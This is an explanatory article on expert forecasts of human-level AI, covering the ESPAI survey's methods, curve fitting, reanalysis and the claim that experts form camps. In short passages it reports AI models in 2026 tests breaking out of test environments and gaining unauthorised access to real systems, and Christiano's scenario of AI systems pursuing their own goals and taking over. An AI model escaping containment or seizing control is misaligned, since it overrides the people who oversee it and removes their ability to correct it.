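# What AI Experts Forecast, and Whether They Divide into Camps

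## What is being forecast, and which camps are experts said to form?

An AI forecast is an estimate of when machines will reach some level of ability, or of what will happen once they do. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has gathered these estimates through the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it sends to researchers who publish at the leading AI venues. Other groups have asked experienced forecasters and the public similar questions.

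Most people see expert forecasts in headlines, and the headlines seem to conflict. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) cited experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. About a year earlier, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* had reported that the typical specialist did not expect it so soon. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reported that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. These reports could all be accurate, because they don't concern the same event or the same experts, and none of the headlines gives a probability.

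### What counts as arrival

ESPAI's best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined HLMI in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine therefore counts once someone could build it, even if no employer buys one.

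Other respondents got a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The two definitions lead respondents to picture different things, even though they sound equivalent. Someone thinking about a surgeon's tasks might consider reading a scan, making an incision and closing a wound, and find it believable that a machine will one day do each of them better. Asked about the occupation, the same person may picture the whole working day, including a patient on the table and a hospital that has to trust whoever operates. A machine taking over all of that feels much further off.

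Full automation of labor (FAOL) should logically come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If a surgeon's job is a bundle of tasks, or one large and complicated task, then machines that can do every task can also do the surgeon's job. Yet the combined forecast of respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance only by 2116. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. They suggest that some people may consider physical work only when asked about occupations, or may assume, despite the instructions, that FAOL requires adoption. A journalist could truthfully attribute either date to AI researchers, using the same survey.

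Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term than HLMI. Computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris, whose paper *VET* (2026) sorts public talk about AI, uses it to mean AI that can meet or surpass human performance across nearly all tasks. Unlike HLMI, this definition doesn't require AI to do every task, and it sets no condition about cost.

Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people, whereas AGI need only match them. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) defines superintelligence as the theoretical point at which AI's capabilities exceed human intelligence. That definition doesn't specify whose intelligence or by how much, so speakers set their own thresholds. Gizmodo quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as expecting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk expected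 AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and was "100%" sure of AI smarter than all humans combined by 2030. Amodei's target is close to Morris's AGI and Musk's 2030 target is very different, but Gizmodo's writer treated AGI and superintelligence as one idea.

### Probabilities, medians and curves

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a certain date, such as a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. A distribution gives that chance for every date. For a milestone such as HLMI, it is usually drawn as a curve that rises from zero towards 100% over time, and the median is the year when the curve crosses 50%.

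The combined ESPAI curve from 2023 gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Editors could use the same curve to write either that researchers see a real chance of human-level AI by 2027 or that they don't expect it until the late 2040s.

"Median" can also mean the middle answer when everyone's answers to a question are put in order. Suppose five researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5%, although the average is about 17% and two of the five are seriously worried. One of the most repeated figures in the field is a median of this kind. In January 2024 news outlets reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the survey found that half of the respondents gave a chance of 5% or more to human extinction or "similarly permanent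 and severe disempowerment". The 5% is the middle answer and doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed.

### Surveys, tournaments and panels

The way forecasts are gathered affects how useful they are. A survey asks many people once, which is a good way to show the range of opinion in a field but a less good way to get respondents to think hard. The 2023 ESPAI surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six AI venues the year before. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he doubts most of them perform a careful risk analysis.

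In a forecasting tournament, a smaller group answers a set of questions, and the organisers score each answer when its date arrives. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together AI experts, other specialists and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, had been highly accurate. Participants forecast the risk of catastrophes and then tried to persuade one another. This method is limited because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades.

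A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so a shift in the answers is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds than it is in ESPAI, whose respondents change between editions because it recruits from recent publications. The Forecasting Research Institute began such a panel in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Gizmodo's "average expert" comes from LEAP, and the disagreement in the headline was a 23% chance that the panel's experts gave to a scenario of very rapid progress, which is far from ruling it out.

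Much of what the public hears about AI's future comes from individuals rather than from these methods. These individuals choose their own definitions and often give no number, and the idea that experts form camps developed around them.

### The story of camps

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a news agency piece from September, describes a debate that has "hardened into warring camps", with a cautious middle. Its doomers include Amodei and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Facing them are accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long dismissed their warnings as overblown. The big technology companies stand between. In Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) the contest comes down to Amodei, who warns that AI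 could wipe out humanity, against Huang, who calls that nonsense.

Accounts of such camps date back to at least 2023, when Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divided people into those worried about far-future risks, those alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes of the day, and those motivated by profit or national security.

Morris gives the most careful classification. She sorts narratives about AI by their attitude toward it (valence), how effective they portray it as being (effectiveness), and how quickly they portray progress, adoption and impact as coming (trajectory). Hype is positive and portrays AI as powerful and fast-moving. Doom portrays AI the same way but is negative about it. Denial is also negative, but portrays AI as weak and slow to improve. Normalcy is neutral to positive and portrays AI as moderately capable, with slow change.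 Morris thinks all four exaggerate something. For most purposes, they reduce to three groups of people: enthusiasts, the alarmed, and skeptics.

Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, make the enthusiasts' case in *Built for broad benefit*. They compare AI with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. They argue that technology has reliably brought prosperity over time, so the aim should be to make AI cheap and plentiful and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They expect AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research by March 2028. They also write that automating everything would be dangerous, and they want an international body that could slow development when necessary. Altman was plainer the year before, in an essay excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025).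 He wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and called the likely gains to quality of life enormous.

Paul Christiano is one of the alarmed experts. He once led work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, and he recently joined the board of its foundation. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after.

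Christiano has also given estimates for two different events. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put at one in three the chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He put the chance of an actual takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The figures are compatible because an AI that could seize power might not do so. He worries that there is no dependable way to make sure it doesn't, and he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, likewise said publicly in September that the company does not yet have a plan for ensuring this, and put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10%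 over the next decade, The Straits Times reported.

The skeptics reject both the promise and the warning. Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, called AI boosters and doomers flip sides of the same coin in an interview with the broadcaster KQED. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, describes a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna regard such estimates as "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They think the exercise lets powerful people picture themselves as heroes while ignoring people like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 after a facial recognition search wrongly matched his photograph to footage of a theft.

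This suspicion has a commercial side. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) included the skeptics' view that warnings from AI companies help make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. A warning can serve a company's interests and still be sincere, or correct.

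The skeptics' case has two parts, and one could be right without the other. Wrongful arrests are a harm whether AI turns out weak or strong, but the claim that superhuman AI is mere sales talk depends on what the systems can do, and Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024. Morris argues that people who deny AI's usefulness already have to overlook much evidence from programming, medicine and mathematics.

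Some accounts describe more than two camps. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, and Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) divides people into power users, doubters and resisters, based more on how they use AI than on what they predict. Accounts also disagree about who belongs in which camp. eNCA describes Amodei as a leading doomer, while Morris uses one of Amodei's essays as an example of Hype.

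### Four claims that evidence can test

Whether the camps exist among experts in general depends on what many experts believe, not on which camp Amodei belongs to. Testing the story therefore means restating it as claims about those beliefs that experts' answers could contradict.

1. Views on timing bunch at two ends. A chart of experts' dates for human-level AI would then show one hump a few years away and another many decades off, with few people in between. One broad spread would count against the claim.
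2. Hope and fear belong to different people. Experts who see a good chance of a wonderful outcome would give almost none to disaster, and the other way round. Checking this takes both answers from the same person, since a group average could hide either pattern.
3. Expecting fast progress goes with expecting high risk. Christiano on one side and Bender and Hanna on the other fit this well. Altman and Pachocki do not, because they expect speed and are mostly hopeful, so the claim can only be about a tendency: people with earlier dates would, on the whole, give higher odds of catastrophe.
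4. Company insiders and outside academics line up on opposite sides. Gizmodo's headline, with Big Tech against the average expert, has this shape. eNCA's list of doomers does not, since it draws on both groups. A fair test would put identical questions to each.

Someone who accepted all four would more or less have to pick a side, because taking AI's benefits seriously would mean siding with the people who discount its dangers.

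Many of the forecasts relevant to these claims are a few years old, and AI has advanced considerably since. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproven since 1859, and Meta's AI chief saw the proof as the start of a much larger change, according to The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026). Morris notes that AI now writes a large share of the code at several technology companies and has found serious security flaws that human specialists missed, though its abilities remain uneven in ways that human abilities are not. During tests in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune's report on Coxon.

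## How does the Expert Survey on Progress in AI collect and combine forecasts?

Respondents to the 2023 survey typed numbers into text boxes, and Grace and colleagues later combined these answers into a curve that gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. The researchers had to decide whom to invite, how to ask about time, what kind of curve to fit to each person's answers and how to average the results. Some of these decisions hardly affect the outcome, but one can shift the 2047 date by a quarter of a century.

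### Finding the respondents

Grace and colleagues listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those addresses worked. Selecting people this way means the organisers don't have to judge who is an expert, and anyone can check the selection. It also gives a doctoral student with one co-authored paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and excludes people who build AI at companies but never publish.

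The invitation deliberately described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, since people who worry about AI might be more likely than others to answer a survey about its dangers. But it included the organisers' names and links to earlier editions, so a curious recipient could find out more.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tested whether payment would raise the response rate by putting the addresses in random order, offering the first 1,003 people $50 or an equivalent gift to charity, and offering the next 1,003 nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes. Most recipients got their invitation on 15 October 2023 and four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. 2,778 people answered at least one question, or 15% of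 those with working addresses.

### Who gets which question

The survey has far more questions than anyone would answer in 16 minutes, so each respondent gets a random selection. Katja Grace, who has led every edition, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023 the HLMI forecast used 1,714 people's answers and the FAOL forecast used 774. Each respondent also estimated dates for four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, which produced about 250 estimates per task. People rarely skipped questions, although some critics took these smaller numbers to mean that they had. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

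The survey randomly assigns respondents either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, so the two groups should be similar. The large gap between their dates must then come mainly from the difference between the questions. But no respondent got both questions, so the survey can't show whether one person would have given two incompatible dates.

The groups also differed in what they were asked and told before the main question. People in the FAOL group first forecast when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it, before forecasting the automation of every occupation. People in the HLMI group did none of this, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention both differences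 as possible reasons for the gap. It seems plausible that thinking about the hardest job to automate would lead people to give later dates, although nobody has tested that by itself.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked all respondents one common question, which was how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. This design helps show whether experts divide into camps, because it records each person's probabilities for both good and bad outcomes.

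### What changed between editions

AI Impacts has kept the survey's wording almost identical since 2016, including a mistake described below, so that it can compare editions. The pool of respondents has changed more.

The 2016 edition had 352 respondents, all authors at NeurIPS or ICML. The 2022 edition used the same conferences and had 738 respondents. That year the organisers invited only a random half of the authors because they were sharing the addresses with another survey. Grace also tried different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitation and saw no systematic effect on the response rate.

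The 2023 survey expanded to six venues and added some new questions, including one about the risk of human extinction within 100 years. To check whether the wider pool had changed the answers, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. This group's opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

The 2024 edition had 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The invitation included a link where people who didn't want to take part could say why, but only a handful used it.

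### Two ways of asking about time

Half of the respondents got what Grace and colleagues call the fixed-probabilities framing. They estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-years framing and estimated the chance that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. For occupations and narrower tasks, the last period was 50 years instead of 40. The 40 was an error in an earlier edition, which the organisers kept so that they could compare results. Each respondent had the same framing throughout.

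In principle, the framing shouldn't matter. For example, a researcher might think HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years and, until it arrives, the same chance of arriving each year. This researcher would answer about 3, 20 and 66 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and about 29%, 50% and 75% in the fixed-years framing, and all six answers would lie on the same probability curve.

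Real respondents are less consistent. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, people in the fixed-years group gave systematically later forecasts than the other group. Neither framing is obviously neutral, so Grace and colleagues combine them. They turn everyone's answers into curves mainly because they can't average a number of years with a percentage.

### From three answers to one curve

Before fitting anything, the organisers drop incomplete answers and answers in which the chance of a milestone falls over time. A falling chance is impossible because a milestone reached by 2033 has also been reached by 2043. In 2023 these and smaller exclusions removed at most about 1,360 of 17,793 answers. The organisers also changed "2033" to 10 where the question asked for a number of years, and replaced "never" with 100 million years. The exact size of that number made no difference to the results.

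They then fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. The gamma distribution is a standard family of curves for waiting times, and it gives the chance of arrival within *t* years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. When *k* is 1, the curve is exponential, as for the imagined researcher who saw the same chance in every year. When *k* is larger, the curve stays low at first and then climbs, which suits someone who thinks HLMI is almost impossible this decade but likely in the next.

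A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. The fitting procedure looks for the values of *k* and *θ* that make the curve miss by as little as possible. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the respondent's probabilities at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, it minimises

[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

Fitting gamma curves also assumes that HLMI will eventually come, which respondents may not believe. Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so none can exactly represent the forecast of someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that HLMI will never come.

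To combine the curves, Grace and colleagues take each future year in turn and average the probabilities that all the curves give for it:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline year is the one in which this average reaches 50%.

Averaging the years directly would be misleading because a few enormous answers would dominate the result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the raw answers for the number of years until FAOL had a 50% chance had a mean of about 784,000 and a median of 70.

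Forecasts can also be combined without curves, by taking the median answer to each question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, includes a table of these medians for FAOL: 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The median for a 50% chance therefore points to 2116, while the averaged curve from the same survey reaches 50% in 2136. The two results can differ because the curve also uses the fixed-years answers and is an average rather than a median.

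### An invented example

Suppose there are only three respondents, each with an exponential curve, and their medians are 5, 20 and 80 years. These numbers are made up for illustration. A respondent with a median of *m* years gives arrival within *t* years a chance of 1 − 2^(−t/m), so the averaged curve is

F̄(t) = 1 − ⅓ [2^(−t/5) + 2^(−t/20) + 2^(−t/80)]

At 17.3 years, the three respondents' chances are 91%, 45% and 14%, which average 50%. Averaging their chances for other years gives the last row of this table.

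| Curve | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent with a 5-year median | 0.8 | 5 | 17 |
| Respondent with a 20-year median | 3.0 | 20 | 66 |
| Respondent with an 80-year median | 12 | 80 | 266 |
| Average of the three curves | 1.8 | 17 | 142 |

The averaged curve reaches 50% at about 17 years, while the average of the three medians is 35 years. The early part of the curve comes mostly from the respondent with the earliest forecast, who gives a 22% chance at 1.8 years, while the others give 6% and less than 2%. By year 142, the two respondents with earlier forecasts are practically certain, but the average is only 90% because the third gives 71%.

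If all three respondents had agreed on the middle curve, the average would have been that curve, which takes 63 years to go from 10% to 90%. Because they disagree, the average takes 140 years, so more than half of its width comes from differences between the respondents.

An averaged curve can be wide even if nobody is unsure. If the same three people were each certain of their date, the average would jump to 33% at year 5, 67% at year 20 and 100% at year 80, and a reader might think the field was very uncertain. The published HLMI curve could likewise come from researchers who all feel unsure or from confident groups who disagree with each other. One has to look at the individual curves to tell which.

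The shaded band on the survey's graphs is a 95% confidence interval for the average forecast. It shows how far the average might have moved with a different random sample of respondents, not how much respondents disagree. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, and Grace and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean opinions converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

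### How much the analysis matters

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data on its site and plans to use the code for later editions. Adamczewski took the respondents' answers as given and examined how different analysis choices change the results.

The gamma curve matters least, even though it fits some people badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, nearly ruling out a longer wait. This happens because the fitting rule penalizes a miss of a few percentage points equally anywhere on the scale, although moving from 90% to nearly 100% changes a belief much more than moving from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski estimates that the rule produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. But when he used curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original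 fits were acceptable.

The method of averaging matters more. Adamczewski used the median of the curves instead of their mean, so the combined probability for each year is the middle respondent's. In the invented example, the median curve is that of the person with the 20-year median. It reaches 10% later than the mean does (3 years instead of 1.8) and 90% much earlier (66 years instead of 142). Adamczewski also found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it for HLMI, FAOL and all four of the named occupations, which makes the combined forecast look more confident.

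It isn't clear whether the mean or the median is better. A minority with extreme views can stretch the mean curve, while the median doesn't reflect how extreme those views are. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is more sensitive than averaging probabilities to the difference between 0.1% and 1%. If one forecast is 10% and the other drops from 1% to 0.1%, the average probability falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, but the geometric mean falls from about 3.2% to 1%. He couldn't use this method on the survey because many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can pull the whole result to that value.

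His most consequential choice was to pool the HLMI and FAOL questions into one forecast. He treats them as two ways of asking about the same event and gives them equal weight.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

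(The 2110 for FAOL is Adamczewski's own calculation with the original method. The published year is 2116.)

The 50% year moves from 2047 in the published HLMI result to 2073, almost entirely because of the pooling. When Adamczewski kept the questions separate and applied his other changes, the 50% years stayed very close to the published ones. Using the median affects the ends of the curve, which is why the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either question does under the original method.

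One objection to pooling is that people may picture different things when they think about tasks and about occupations. If so, 2073 is a compromise between the answers to two questions and not a better answer to either. Adamczewski is only moderately confident in this step, but he points out that the original analysis already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a great deal. He also argues that readers tend to remember a single number however the results are presented. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the much later FAOL date. Quoting only the HLMI date of 2047 has made researchers as a group sound more confident of early arrival than their answers to both questions justify.

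Adamczewski's most confident recommendation is to show how much respondents disagree, which would not change any headline year. In his pooled forecast, a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. He recommends shading the middle half of the individual curves on the graph and giving two dates instead of one, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

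Adamczewski plotted respondents' individual probabilities for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 and found two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. He calls opinion on the question extremely polarised. He found no such strong split for HLMI in any year. Two camps with different dates would produce clusters like these, but so could confident people whose dates were spread evenly. If their dates ran evenly from 2030 to 2150, about half of them would be nearly certain that FAOL would arrive by 2090 and the other half nearly certain that it wouldn't, even though no gap separated the two groups' dates. Adamczewski acknowledges that some of the spread also comes from the wording, since half of the respondents answered in a framing that produces later dates.

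## When do AI researchers expect human-level AI?

For about ten years, surveyed AI researchers predicted human-level AI around the middle of the century, and their forecasts hardly changed. Then, in little more than a year, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) shifted 13 years earlier.

### Ten years of steady dates

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 with 170 respondents. Some had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on artificial general intelligence, others belonged to the Greek AI society, and the rest were among the most cited authors in the field. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

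Müller and Bostrom and ESPAI both use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but Müller and Bostrom's definition is easier to meet. It requires a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, whereas ESPAI's requires one that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The same researcher could have given a later date in ESPAI without changing their mind, so ESPAI's later dates don't show that the field lost confidence after 2013.

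The first ESPAI survey, in 2016, put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2061. Three years later, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. They asked about machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks, a slightly lower bar than ESPAI's, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. They also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. That group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that individual researchers had started to expect HLMI sooner.

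The 2022 ESPAI survey gave almost the same date as the first. AI Impacts originally reported the date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later revised it to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance by | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 10% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040–2050 | – | – |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | before 2037 | 2136 |
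| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | – | 2060 | – | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

(Dashes mark figures that a survey didn't ask for or doesn't give among its main results.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, so the expected wait fell from about 45 years to about 38. This is roughly what we would see if AI had progressed as fast as researchers expected.

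### The jump in 2023

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the 50% date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested both changes among the people who had answered in years, using a method that limits the influence of extreme answers, and found both statistically significant. Including more publication venues in 2023 hardly affected the answers, so it doesn't explain the change.

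Researchers seem to have shortened the whole timetable by a third or more. The forecast date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier and the date for HLMI only 13, but the expected wait for each fell by about 35%, from 142 years to 93 for FAOL and from 37 years to 24 for HLMI. The 10% date for HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, but this shortened the wait from about seven years to about four.

In those months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, other companies followed with their own chatbots, and many well-known researchers signed two public letters about AI's dangers. These events are the obvious cause. Respondents may have been reacting to the systems or to the talk about them, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

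The results of the 2024 edition took longer to appear, and Grace was still describing them as "coming soon" in October 2025. They have since come out in a report subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle suggests earlier dates, but the short summary from AI Impacts gives no year for HLMI or FAOL, so it doesn't show how far they moved. Respondents gave these forecasts two years ago.

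### Nearer milestones, and what comes after HLMI

ESPAI respondents expected its 39 narrower tasks to become feasible sooner than human-level AI. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The combined forecasts from 2023 gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself.

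Six tasks had 50% dates more than ten years away:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it (12 years)
- replicating a high-quality machine learning paper (12)
- installing the electrical wiring in a new home (17)
- researching and writing such a paper (19)
- proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish (22)
- solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27)

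Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable theorems. Todd found that AI progress over the previous 18 months had been faster than AI experts expected (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

The milestone dates moved less than the HLMI date, which came forward by 13 years. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 editions, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and on average the dates came forward by one year. The shifts are more alike as proportions of the remaining wait. If a task was expected in 2029 in the 2022 edition and in 2028 in the 2023 edition, the wait fell from seven years to five, which is not far from the proportional fall in the wait for HLMI.

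The changes since the 2016 survey are harder to explain. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the two surveys and found that the dates for 15 had moved later and three had moved earlier, even though the date for HLMI, which includes all of them, had moved earlier. The dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. Perhaps respondents in 2023 were more optimistic about AI in general than about the specific tasks they were asked about. Or the earlier forecasts for specific tasks may have proved too optimistic, and respondents may have corrected those without correcting the forecast for HLMI.

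ESPAI respondents also estimate how fast things would move once HLMI exists. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. For a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress worldwide, the medians were 20% and 80%. Respondents also assessed an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, including research on AI, and within five years make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. These medians have barely changed since 2016, when the only difference was 50% in place of 60%, even though researchers now expect HLMI sooner.

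### How far individual researchers differ

The 2047 date comes from the averaged curve, though many people describe it as the median researcher's date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls it "a median estimate". The median answers to the questions themselves were different. Among people who answered in years, the median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, or 2043. Among people who answered with probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years, or by 2063, was 50%.

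Adamczewski published the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the raw answers. The answers below come from respondents who gave a number of years, counted from 2023.

| Years until | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 |
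| 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 |

About one respondent in seven thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 or sooner, and a similar share thought it wouldn't reach a 50% chance until 2073 or later. Everyone in this table answered the same question in the same form, so differences in wording can't explain the range.

The forecasts look more like one broad spread than two camps, however. If most researchers belonged to either an early or a late group, there would probably be few forecasts in some part of the range between 7 and 50 years. The median of 20 years is a little under three times the early figure, and the late figure is two and a half times the median, roughly as expected from a single spread with a longer tail of late forecasts. Three points can't rule out a gap, but Adamczewski's histograms for HLMI, which use all the answers,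 show no strong split either.

AI researchers don't report feeling very divided about when HLMI will exist. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Their forecasts are so far apart that some of them must have either underestimated their disagreement or considered a difference of twenty years moderate.

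Forecasts differ by where respondents studied. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Grace and colleagues found that Asian graduates expected it significantly sooner than North American graduates in all three editions of the survey. In 2016, the combined forecasts were 30 years for the Asian group and 74 for the North American group, and the two have moved closer together since. Nobody has a good explanation for the regional difference. Seniority and number of citations did not predict people's dates in 2016.

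### Asking for years or for probabilities

The form of the question affects forecasts more than where respondents studied. In 2023, some respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach given probabilities, and they put a 50% chance at 17 years. Others were asked how likely HLMI was within given numbers of years, and their answers reached 50% at 34 years. AI Impacts would have reported 2040 or 2057 if it had used only one form, but it weighted the two equally and got 2047. The 17-year gap between the forms is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved after the release of ChatGPT.

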